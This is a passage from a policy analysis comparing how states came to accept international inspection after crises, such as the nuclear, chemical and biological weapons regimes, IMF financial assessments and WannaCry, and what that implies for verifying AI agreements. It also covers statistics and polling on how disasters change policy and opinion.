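The protocol limits where inspectors can go. Outside nuclear plant sites, they normally need a question about the state's declarations, or an inconsistency in them, to justify a visit. A state that cannot open an undeclared location must try to satisfy them at a neighbouring one or by other means, and it can protect commercial secrets during a visit. Negotiators also dropped some early proposals. States report exports of specialised equipment but report imports only when the IAEA asks, and they do not report "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The protocol is still clearly on rung 5, because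 the IAEA decides when to ask and a government that refuses comes under suspicion.

### Who accepted it

Each state chooses whether to conclude a protocol, and acceptance was slow. By March 2009, 90 NPT members had concluded one. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counted 144 states with a protocol in force on 30 June 2025, and 47 with a safeguards agreement but no protocol. Guinea and Somalia have joined since, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), bringing the total to at least 146.

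These numbers make the achievement look larger than it is. The IAEA has simplified arrangements for 99 countries with little or no nuclear material, and at least 52 of the 144 must be among them. Timor-Leste, whose protocol took effect in 2024, has almost nothing to inspect. By Downs and colleagues' measure, such acceptances are shallow. But Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which have large nuclear industries with commercial secrets, also accepted the protocol. Their acceptance is the strongest historical evidence that a shock can lead capable states to accept short-notice inspection without a threat. All four had given up nuclear weapons and admitted IAEA inspectors long before 1991, so the protocol went only one step beyond what they already accepted.

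The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, a status list for the end of 2024, does not include Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia or Syria. Algeria had signed its protocol but not brought it into force. Brazil argues that the protocol is voluntary and should not become a standard obligation, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website.

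Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003, after an exile group had exposed its secret nuclear work. It never ratified the protocol, but applied it from January 2016 as part of a deal that lifted sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. By June 2026 the European Union was complaining that the IAEA could not verify even the highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared earlier. A government that accepts inspections in return for sanctions relief may well stop accepting them when the relief ends.

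The United States has itself become less insistent on the protocol. In July 2026 it agreed to a nuclear cooperation deal that does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the protocol and would allow the kingdom to enrich uranium, Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026) reported. The inspection text allows visits on as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. The IAEA had also been looking at declared sites in Iraq.

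The five nuclear-weapon states carry a much lighter burden. The NPT does not oblige them to accept safeguards, though all five have volunteered some. Other countries insisted that they share the inconvenience, and Rosenthal and colleagues judge that the Board could not have approved the protocol otherwise. The United States accepted every measure but kept the right to exclude activities on national security grounds, and its protocol entered into force only in January 2009. China and Russia accepted only measures that bear on their dealings with states without nuclear weapons. These protocols are largely gestures, because nobody expects the IAEA to find a secret bomb programme in a country that is allowed to have bombs. The states that pressed hardest for intrusive inspections therefore had little reason to worry about undergoing them.

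### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody has requested

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war, but it let states keep stocks and gave no one the job of checking compliance. Iraq had joined it, yet from 1983 its forces used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops. UN experts confirmed in 1984 that mustard gas and a nerve agent had been used in Iran, and in 1986 they identified Iraqi forces as responsible. In March 1988 Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand people. The Security Council still imposed no penalty, largely because several major powers preferred Iraq to Iran.

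Diplomats in Geneva had begun discussing a complete ban on chemical weapons well before Iraq's attacks. In April 1984 the United States presented a draft treaty with "anytime, anywhere" inspections, which would have required a suspected state to open any site within 24 hours, with no right to refuse. Many observers thought Washington expected Moscow to reject the inspections, but the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987. American defence and intelligence officials then had to consider Soviet inspections of their own most secret sites, and by 1991 the United States was asking for weaker rules.

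The compromise was managed access, which Britain had tested in practice inspections at its own military bases. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected government can keep the team outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after it lands in the country, although inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime. The government may also cover equipment, log off computers, remove sensitive papers and admit the team only to a random selection of rooms, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is obeying the treaty.

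Chemists can often find traces of a nerve agent after a hurried clean-up, so a delay of four and a half days need not ruin an inspection. The same delay would matter more with AI, because an operator could copy a model's weights elsewhere and delete them from a data centre in much less time.

Routine inspections of declared chemical plants and weapons stores, which are on rung 4, have worked well enough for members to destroy the stocks they declared. No state has asked for a challenge inspection. The United States accused Iran of violating the Convention soon after it took effect, but did not request one. After the April 2018 attack on Douma in Syria, which killed about 43 people, Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described a request as "uncharted territory". Governments have good reasons not to ask. A team that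 finds nothing appears to clear the accused, a request may expose the intelligence behind it, and the accused can ask for an inspection in return. The United States has less reason to worry about a return inspection, because a 1998 law lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security.

The Convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), uses gentler methods. According to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, it has successfully handled a range of failures to carry out the treaty, starting with informal clarifications and technical help. The possibility of a challenge inspection may make governments more willing to clear up doubts this way, though this is hard to prove because nobody uses that power.

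Syria shows how quickly a state can accept intrusive inspection under threat of military force. A sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus on 21 August 2013 killed hundreds of people, and the United States prepared to bomb. By mid-September Syria had applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors arrived on 1 October with the right to visit any site that another member identified. They oversaw the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons afterwards, and in 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights. Syria seems to have admitted inspectors because of the threat of air strikes rather than the sarin attack itself, as Iraq had admitted them because of its defeat.

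Iraq's gas attacks strengthened the case for the Convention, but the end of the Cold War probably did more. The United States and the Soviet Union owned by far the largest stocks, and in 1990 they agreed to stop production and destroy most of what they had. By then their generals saw poison gas as a burden. The two states could accept inspectors because they no longer had much worth hiding in that field.

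### The Cuban missile crisis and the 1963 test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Fear of war was not enough to bring inspection. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed that the UN would check the removal of the missiles, but Fidel Castro refused to let its inspectors into Cuba. American ships and aircraft instead photographed the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet freighters.

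The United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests since 1958. Each could detect explosions in the air or under water from a distance, but underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors, at one stage about 20 times a year. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year. The Americans lowered their demand to seven, and neither side compromised further.

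Kennedy needed a treaty that two thirds of the Senate would support, and many senators thought even seven inspections too few. Khrushchev saw inspection as a cover for spying. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, so foreign inspectors travelling through it might have seen how weak it was. The crisis had frightened both leaders into wanting an agreement, but it had not reduced the risks that inspection posed to the Soviet Union.

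The Partial Test Ban Treaty avoided the problem of inspections by leaving out underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished it in less than two weeks in July 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on their own instruments to detect violations. The treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout from testing, a large benefit to public health, but it did not provide for inspectors, and both countries went on to explode hundreds of weapons underground. States did not adopt a complete ban with on-site inspections until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

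Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors eventually visited each other's missile bases. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that the two countries accepted inspections of these weapons before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first START treaty of 1991 allowed short-notice visits to suspect sites and permanent monitors at some factories. No disaster immediately preceded these agreements. Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy, and each side got the same access that it gave. Inspections lasted only while both countries wanted them, and Russia stopped American inspections under the successor treaty, New START, in August 2022. It suspended its participation the next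 year, citing Western support for Ukraine.

### The biological protocol and the anthrax letters

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing or possessing biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. An accidental release of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Defectors began exposing the programme in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

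This exposure had an effect similar to that of the discovery in Iraq, and in 1995 members began to negotiate a protocol. By 2001 they had a text of about 200 pages that would have required declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, announced that his government could not support it, even with amendments. He argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' confidential information at risk.

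The first objection was serious because a laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria in ordinary brewing equipment and clean up within hours, so inspectors would have found much less than they do at a uranium plant. In the worked example's terms, the share of risk removed, e, was low. The sovereignty cost was high because the United States had the world's leading biotechnology industry and a large, partly secret defence programme against germ weapons.

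Seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, the United States was in the middle of a biological attack. Letters containing anthrax spores had gone to news organisations and two senators, and they eventually killed five people and infected seventeen others. The attack was sudden and public, it targeted members of Congress, and negotiators had already drafted a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Yet in December, at a conference to review the Convention, the United States proposed ending the mandate of the group that had negotiated the protocol. Delegates suspended the conference for a year and then agreed only to annual discussions among experts.

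At home, Congress tightened the rules on who may hold dangerous pathogens, and spending on biodefence rose steeply, which gave the government more laboratories it did not want foreigners to enter. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before any trial. Inspectors looking for a state programme would probably not have stopped him, so the attacks were a weaker argument for the protocol than they first appeared. But American officials did not know this in December 2001, and the fear of further attacks by states or terrorists did not change their position on the protocol.

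### What the successful cases had in common

The table leaves out the inspections in Iraq and Syria under threat of force, because they tell us little about voluntary agreement.

| Case | Had someone broken a weaker rule? | Who would have carried the new burden? | Was a text under way? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Yes, Iraq | Mainly states without nuclear weapons | Yes, after the IAEA had prepared one | Rung 5 in at least 146 states |
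| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes, Iraq | All members, but the largest owners were already giving up the weapons | Yes, for years | Rung 4 in practice, rung 5 on paper |
| Test ban, 1963 | No, the missiles in Cuba broke no treaty | Both superpowers, especially the Soviet Union | Yes, since 1958 | No inspections |
| Biological protocol, 2001 | Yes, the Soviet Union | Heavily the United States | Yes, since 1995 | No protocol |

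Broken rules mattered because states could see exactly what to repair. Most countries already had nuclear inspections in 1991, so nobody had to argue about whether they were acceptable in principle. The IAEA could point to the undeclared buildings at Al Tuwaitha and ask for access to buildings like them. A prepared text also helped, but all four cases had one, so it cannot explain why two failed.

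The biological case had both a known treaty violation and a draft inspection agreement, but it still failed because the most powerful member would have had to open a field in which it led the world. Who bears the burden of inspection therefore seems to matter most. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial exception, since the strongest states did submit to regular inspections, but they had already decided to give up the weapons. Four cases cannot prove a rule, but some evidence that the burden mattered predates the outcomes. Khrushchev was calling inspection espionage well before 1962, and American companies had objected to inspection visits to biological facilities for years before 2001.

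AI in 2026 looks more like the two failures, because the United States and China would carry most of the burden of inspection and neither is giving up the technology. There is also no international rule on AI, so a disaster would not reveal cheating in the way that Iraq did. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, and recommends building a limited system for AI that states can quickly extend when they have the will. A duty to report incidents could be a start, and a government caught hiding an accident would then give others a specific reason to ask for access. But having a limited system in place would not be enough, since the biological weapons convention had been in force for 26 years when the United States rejected the protocol meant to strengthen it.

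## The 2008 financial crisis and the WannaCry attack

Nine years after the United States rejected inspections of its biological laboratories, it accepted regular outside reviews of its financial system, another field in which it led the world. In September 2010, two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) made these financial stability reviews compulsory for the United States, China and 23 other jurisdictions, though nobody had threatened them. Finance is also more like AI than weapons are, because private companies run most of it and do business across borders. The same is true of the internet, through which the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in May 2017, but governments responded to that attack without agreeing to any outside checks.

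### A voluntary review after the Asian crisis

In 1997 and 1998 a currency crisis that began in Thailand ruined banks across East Asia. Foreign lenders had known little about how weak those banks were. In 1999 the IMF and the World Bank set up the Financial Sector Assessment Program, which sends specialists to study a country's banks and regulators and recommend changes. Assessments were voluntary for member countries, so the programme began on rung 3.

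Most governments took part, but some important ones stayed out. US government auditors reported in GAO's *International Financial Crises* (2003) that some major emerging markets had not completed assessments, mainly because participation was voluntary. The United States had also not been assessed when its mortgage market collapsed in 2007. An internal evaluation of the programme's first ten years blamed such gaps on voluntary participation, according to Bretton Woods Project's *IFI financial sector assessments of limited use* (2009).

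An assessment might not have prevented the crisis. The same evaluation found that the assessors had ignored individual systemically important institutions and links between countries, and had relied too much on markets to discipline banks. In 2006 IMF staff assessed Ireland's financial system favourably, and two years later the Irish government had to rescue the country's banks.

### How the review became mandatory

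The IMF's Executive Board, which represents the member governments, took the decision on 21 September 2010. Staff had picked the 25 jurisdictions, which together covered almost 90 per cent of the global financial system, by the size of their financial sectors and their links with others (IMF, 2010). Each would have an assessment every five years, covering the main risks to its financial stability, the quality of its supervision, and its ability to manage a crisis. Assessments had been six to seven years apart on average, and some directors wanted them every three years, according to the IMF's *Public Information Notice (PIN) No. 10/135* (2010).

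The Board did this without a new treaty. Article IV of the IMF's founding agreement already requires every member to consult the Fund about its economic policies. The Board made the assessment part of that consultation for countries on the list. It stated that this did "not impose new obligations", although in practice a listed government could no longer decline the assessment. No parliament had to ratify the change, whereas fear of slow ratification helped to defeat the Swiss amendment on nuclear safety in 2015.

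The list has grown twice. Central Banking's *Four more countries have ‘systemically important' financial sectors, says IMF* reported that the Board added Denmark, Finland, Norway and Poland in 2013, by which time 24 of the first 25 jurisdictions had been assessed. The IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (2021) extended the list to 47 jurisdictions, with 32 on a five-year cycle and 15, including Argentina, Malaysia and South Africa, on a ten-year cycle. Most of the newcomers had already been volunteering for regular assessments, so their burden changed little. Slovakia is an exception, as it was assessed in 2007 and then not again until 2025, under the new rule.

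### What the assessors see

The IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program*, a guide for governments, describes a typical visit. A core team of five or six people sends questionnaires at least two months before it arrives, stays for about two weeks, and returns for a second visit if the country is new to the programme. Regulators usually give the team each bank's balance sheet and supervisory data, and sometimes a sample of their examination reports on individual banks. The team uses the data for stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a severe shock.

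The assessors work mainly with the regulators. They also meet banks, but do not ask for business secrets. They keep confidential data within the team, not sharing it even with the Executive Board, and their reports call the banks "Bank A" and "Bank B". Some governments make them read sensitive material in a closed data room. This is rung 4, because a listed state must let the assessors in, but it is a mild version. Assessing what an AI model could do would require far closer contact with the company's most valuable property.

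Governments also decide what to do with the advice. In a 2019 survey, 54 per cent of responding officials said that their country had mostly carried out its recommendations, and 43 per cent said partially. The IMF staff who lead the annual consultations gave a lower estimate, that about three quarters of recommendations had been at least partially carried out. Countries on the mandatory list followed slightly fewer recommendations than the rest, and their most common reason for not following one was technical disagreement.

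The IMF cannot fine a government or order it to change a rule. Governments can keep the final report secret, though the IMF expects them to publish it, as it did with *Austria* (2026), which warned of Austrian banks' exposure to shocks from central and eastern Europe. If an assessment is more than 18 months late, the IMF names the country on a public list, most recently in August 2026. The assessments are also too infrequent to catch fast-moving dangers. The IMF had assessed Switzerland in 2019 and the United States in 2020, and both had serious bank failures in the spring of 2023. An AI regime that copied the five-year cycle would miss several generations of models between visits.

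### The Financial Stability Board and Basel III

At a summit in London in April 2009, leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20), the largest economies, created the Financial Stability Board (FSB). It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 jurisdictions and the European Union. Under the FSB's *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), members commit to applying international financial standards and undergoing periodic reviews by their peers, but the charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Articles that the members approved in 2013 let them withdraw from any activity or decision that conflicts with their own laws or policies (FSB, 2013). The peer reviews were still running in 2026.

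The banking rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors that has met since the 1970s. In 2010 it agreed on Basel III, which made banks rely more on their owners' money and less on borrowing. Basel III raised the minimum for common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, from 2 to 4.5 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need $7 billion of common equity instead of $2 billion. The largest international banks must hold more, under a scoring system that Chatham House cites as one of the lasting reforms.

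Each country writes Basel III into its own law, and since 2012 teams of regulators from other members have compared the national rules with the agreed text and published grades. In December 2014 they graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades. The EU suffered no penalty and kept the main exemptions the reviewers had criticised. The Committee finished the last part of Basel III in 2017 and set a deadline of January 2022. It extended the deadline by a year during the pandemic, but the EU, Britain and the United States all missed the new date.

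| Check | Who carries it out | Can a government refuse? | What happens if it ignores the result | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF stability assessment | IMF staff, joined by the World Bank in developing countries | Not if it is on the list | Staff ask about it in later consultations | 4 |
| FSB peer review | Officials from other members | Yes, if the review conflicts with its laws or policies | Other members criticise it | 3 |
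| Basel review of national rules | Regulators from other members | Members have promised to take part, but have no legal duty to | It gets a poor public grade | 3 |

Rich states wrote most of these rules. The FSB's predecessor, founded in 1999, chose 12 standards to promote worldwide but excluded the countries whose practices it most wanted to change, according to Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board*. Canada's finance minister, Paul Martin, warned that year that governments would not follow rules "'forced' on them by a process in which they did not participate", according to New Rules for Global Finance's *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013*. The FSB now includes China, India, Brazil and other large emerging economies, but most of the world's states remain outside and can give their views only through regional groups.

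### Why states accepted it

All the major economies suffered losses at once, and a bank failure in one country could bring down creditors in another. Each government therefore had a selfish reason to want assessors in the others. All 25 jurisdictions accepted the same duty, so the arrangement was reciprocal, as American and Soviet missile inspections had been.

The IMF also had assessors, a method and eleven years of practice, and many of the listed governments had already promised to take part. FSB members had committed to an assessment every five years, and the IMF published its first assessment of the United States in July 2010, two months before assessments became mandatory. By Downs and colleagues' measure, the 2010 decision was therefore fairly shallow for the United States, though it made its earlier promise harder to drop.

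Regulators had some leverage because they could restrict foreign banks' access to their markets. Since 1991, American law has generally required the Federal Reserve, before it lets a foreign bank open an office, to consider whether the bank's home regulator supervises it comprehensively. Banks could thus lose business abroad if their government supervised them badly or hid how it did so. This leverage was weakest against the United States, whose market foreign banks most wanted to enter. American banks had a different reason to want common checks, since stricter capital rules at home would have put them at a disadvantage against lightly regulated foreign rivals.

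Having two crises in a row also mattered. After the first, governments set up a voluntary programme, and the second began in a country that had not volunteered. Supporters of a mandatory programme could point to that gap, much as the IAEA could point to the undeclared buildings in Iraq.

These explanations would probably have mattered less if the assessments had exposed anything like a weapons secret. In the worked example's terms, the sovereignty cost S was low. Powerful states accepted assessment in finance because the burden was light, even though much of it fell on them. They therefore don't always refuse when the burden is theirs, contrary to the impression left by the biological weapons talks. The financial case is also an exception to the prediction that mandatory assessment seldom follows soon after a disaster.

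### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry program began locking files on computers that ran Microsoft Windows and demanding payment in bitcoin to release them. It copied itself between machines without anyone opening an attachment. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, according to Chatham House. In England it locked devices at over a third of the trusts that run National Health Service hospitals, and other trusts shut down their systems as a precaution. Hospitals cancelled appointments and diverted ambulances. The attack cost the health service £92 million and the world about $8 billion. The spread slowed on the evening of 12 May, after a security researcher registered an internet address he had found in the code, which turned out to work as an off switch.

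Microsoft had issued a patch for the underlying flaw two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The attackers exploited the flaw with a tool that, according to Microsoft, had been stolen from the US National Security Agency. Unknown hackers had published the tool in April.

In December 2017 the United States publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry, and Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan supported the finding. North Korea denied responsibility. The US Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer in 2018, and the European Union imposed sanctions on a North Korean company in 2020. Governments based these conclusions on their own intelligence and on private security firms' analysis of the code. No international body investigated, and there was no realistic proposal to send inspectors to North Korea.

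Most of the reform was national. Britain centralised its response to cyber emergencies and added cyber risks to its central crisis unit's work. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had opened only months before, gained authority from the attack. Internationally, a UN group of government experts had already agreed on a voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure in 2015, so Chatham House gives WannaCry somewhat too much credit for clarifying that hospitals and other critical infrastructure are off limits. The group's successor was finishing its work when WannaCry struck, and it disbanded in June 2017 without agreeing on a report. UN members reaffirmed the norms in 2021, but there was still no means of checking whether states obeyed them.

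### Whether preparation explains the difference

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from their cases that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. They argue that WannaCry produced little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms. On this reading, finance reached rung 4 because the IMF was ready, and cybersecurity stayed at the bottom because it had no comparable institution.

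The explanation is correct but incomplete, because it does not say why nobody had built a body for cybersecurity. In February 2017, three months before WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" and for an independent organisation, like the IAEA, to investigate attacks by states. Governments did not take up the proposal, even after WannaCry and the more damaging NotPetya attack in June, which Britain and the United States later attributed to the Russian military.

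Many of the governments that would have had to approve such an organisation run hacking operations of their own, and a hacking tool loses most of its value once its target knows about it. An investigator tracing WannaCry's origins would have had questions for the National Security Agency as well as for North Korea. Banking data is also confidential, but supervisors in different countries had shared some of it for decades before 2008. States tend to build institutions where openness does them little harm, so having an institution ready before a crisis is partly a sign that states already had little sovereignty to give up in that area.

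Chernobyl supports the same conclusion. The IAEA was as well prepared in 1986 as the IMF was in 2010, and governments used it to adopt a notification duty but refused regular inspections. Institutions seem to affect how quickly states reach a level of oversight they are willing to accept, but that level seems to depend more on what they would lose by being open.

These two cases cannot settle the question, because they differ in other ways. By Chatham House's figures, the financial crisis destroyed more than $2 trillion in asset value, roughly 250 times the cost of WannaCry, so governments had much more reason to act. WannaCry could also be fixed simply by installing a software patch. But the scale of the harm does not explain everything, since COVID-19 did far more harm than either and outside experts still need a state's invitation.

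AI developers want to sell in foreign markets, which gives regulators there some leverage, as in banking. The most capable models can also find software flaws and write code to exploit them, so a government asked to open a laboratory to inspectors after an AI-run cyberattack would be guarding the same kind of secret as in 2017.

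## Statistics and polls on what disasters change

Chernobyl, SARS, Iraq's secret nuclear programme and the 2008 financial crash all led to new international rules, which is one reason people have studied them so closely. Fewer historians study disasters that changed nothing. Anyone who learns from the well-known cases will therefore overestimate how often reform follows a disaster, an error called selection bias.

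The error can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 200 serious disasters lead to reform, and that researchers write about 15 of those 20 but only 10 of the other 180. Reform then follows 15 of the 25 disasters they write about, or 60 per cent, although the true rate is 10 per cent.

Adding cases where reform failed, such as WannaCry or the anthrax letters, helps show what blocks reform, but it cannot show how often disasters lead to reform, because someone still chose the cases. To estimate that rate, researchers need to set a rule for which events qualify, then record what governments did after every one. They also need to include countries that had no unusual disaster, since policy often improves without one.

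### Natural disasters in 85 countries

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compares countries' exposure to floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards with changes in their policies. Its measure of policy comes from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN programme for reducing disaster risk that began in 2005. Governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, in areas such as early warning and emergency preparedness. The paper counts as reform the change in each country's average score between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015.

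They then checked whether countries that had suffered more in 2007–2011 reformed more afterwards. They measured each country's number of hazards, deaths, people affected and economic losses. A flood that would shock one country may be routine in another, so they divided each figure by the country's long-term average, calculated over four periods of 10 to 40 years.

Countries with worse disasters did not reform more. The correlation was very weak and slightly negative on all four measures, and it stayed that way when the researchers controlled for countries' income, starting scores and type of hazard. About three quarters of the 85 countries raised their scores, so a historian who looked only at those with the worst disasters would probably have found reform in most of them and credited the disasters.

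Results varied widely between countries. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses several times their usual level, including those from the earthquake and tsunami that wrecked Japan's Fukushima plant. Chile then reported the second-largest improvement in the sample, while Japan reported none.

The scores are weak evidence because governments rated themselves. Officials who have just lived through a catastrophe may judge their own preparations more harshly, which would hide some real reforms. An average near zero could also include a few large changes like the one that followed Chernobyl. And floods are familiar, whereas governments would learn something new about AI from its first disaster and might revise their estimate of the danger much more. Still, the scores cover policies that a government could adopt at home without admitting foreigners. If severe disasters do not reliably lead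 to even those policies, there is little reason to expect them to reliably lead governments to accept international inspectors.

Cities seem to respond more, though narrowly. Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, found that in countries with more capacity to adapt, cities that lost more money to a disaster did more to prepare for that kind of disaster and for emergencies in general. But where disasters became more frequent, cities did less about other kinds of hazard. A government that responded to AI the same way would protect its power grid after an AI-run attack on it, but do less about models that might escape their operators.

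### Reactor building after nuclear accidents

Nuclear accidents changed national energy policy far more than they changed international inspection. Three estimates of the fall in reactor building are quite different. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) looks at when countries started to build reactors. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) counts the reactors in operation. The largest figures come from Just Security's AI policy commentary *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment*, which quotes them as a warning to the AI industry.

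| Source | Measure | After Three Mile Island | After Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csereklyei | Capacity of the reactors that 31 countries began to build each year, 1965–2009 | No worldwide effect | A significant worldwide fall, which wore off in some regions after 10 to 30 years |
| Makarin and colleagues | Yearly growth in the number of working reactors in 34 countries | No estimate | Growth fell by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country per year |
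| Estimates in Just Security | Reactor construction | A fall of 72 per cent worldwide | Countries became more than 90 per cent less likely to build |

Estimates of Three Mile Island's effect differ partly because nuclear construction was already slowing in the 1970s. Inflation and high interest rates had made large power plants expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, dates the decline in new building to 1975, four years before the accident, and Csereklyei dates it to 1977. A simple comparison of the years before and after 1979 would count the whole decline as an effect of the accident, so the 72 per cent figure may well be too high. But Csereklyei's own result may be too low, because she had to leave out most of the plants that companies abandoned half-built after the accident. In the United States, utilities cancelled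 nearly 100 reactor orders, and nobody began building a new reactor for about 30 years.

According to all three sources, Chernobyl reduced reactor construction. The estimate by Makarin and colleagues probably overstates how quickly the decline happened. Reactors take years to build, so most of those due to open in the late 1980s had been ordered long before April 1986, and some of the sudden drop in openings must have come from the collapse in orders in the 1970s. Construction starts better reflect what governments and companies decided after the accident.

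Makarin and colleagues also studied who used the public's fear. They found that the drop was much steeper in democracies. Before Chernobyl, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies were no more likely than others to vote against nuclear power, but afterwards they were. British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it. The accident gave these industries a new argument for something they already wanted, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict. No industry stood to gain in the same way from foreign inspectors at nuclear plants. An AI company behind its rivals might want inspectors in their laboratories, but it would probably have to admit them to its own as well.

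After nuclear accidents, some governments also decided to give up nuclear power, but the IAEA's safety teams still visited only by invitation. Sweden held a referendum after Three Mile Island that led to a decision to phase out nuclear power by 2010. After Fukushima, Germany closed its older reactors at once and set a date for closing the rest. A government that closes its own reactors loses electricity, but it keeps its secrets and can still change its mind. Sweden used that freedom. According to Csereklyei, its government let new plants load fuel after the referendum and did not speed up the phase-out after Chernobyl.

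The comparison with AI is imperfect, because halting AI would be harder even within one country. Sweden could buy or generate electricity in other ways, and turning away from nuclear power gave no rival a military advantage. The United States and China each fear that pausing AI would give a rival such an advantage.

### Opinion before and after a shock

Accidents can change public opinion quickly. American support for nuclear energy fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Don’t let nuclear accidents scare you away from nuclear power* (2020). In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of it fell from 35 to 22 per cent just after Chernobyl.

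Support for regulating AI has already risen sharply among local US officials without any disaster. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in the spring of 2022, and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who thought that government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans. A demonstration of what AI could do was apparently enough to alarm people, although the researchers could not rule out other causes. These officials have no say over treaties, and 57 per cent thought it unlikely that they would have to make any decision about AI in the next few years.

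It is harder to tell how the AI incident of July 2026 affected public opinion, although it was one of the events that began to move governments that year. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In October 2026, 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, six points more than in December 2025. The two polls were ten months apart, so some of the increase may reflect a general cooling towards AI, which Gallup found among Americans in 2026 after two years of warming.

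The timing is slightly more consistent with an effect of the incident. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, 68 per cent of respondents said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, the same as in the spring. The interviews ran from 16 June to 19 July, so they could have captured only part of any reaction. If opinion was still flat then, most of the rise that Navigator measured may have come later. But the two organisations asked different questions of different people, so this is weak evidence. Over the same months, opposition to a data centre near the respondent's home rose by 12 points to 61 per cent, so opinion could change quickly on a matter that affected people directly.

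Support for regulation was already so high in 2026 that a disaster had little room to increase it. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), published on 13 July, 89 per cent wanted independent reviewers to examine the most powerful systems before release. At the end of September, 86 per cent backed independent safety standards for AI companies in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 73 per cent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. The two polls' questions differ too much for the three-point gap to show a fall in support. A disaster could still make people care more strongly about what they already believe, which a yes-or-no question would not measure.

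### What Americans think of international oversight

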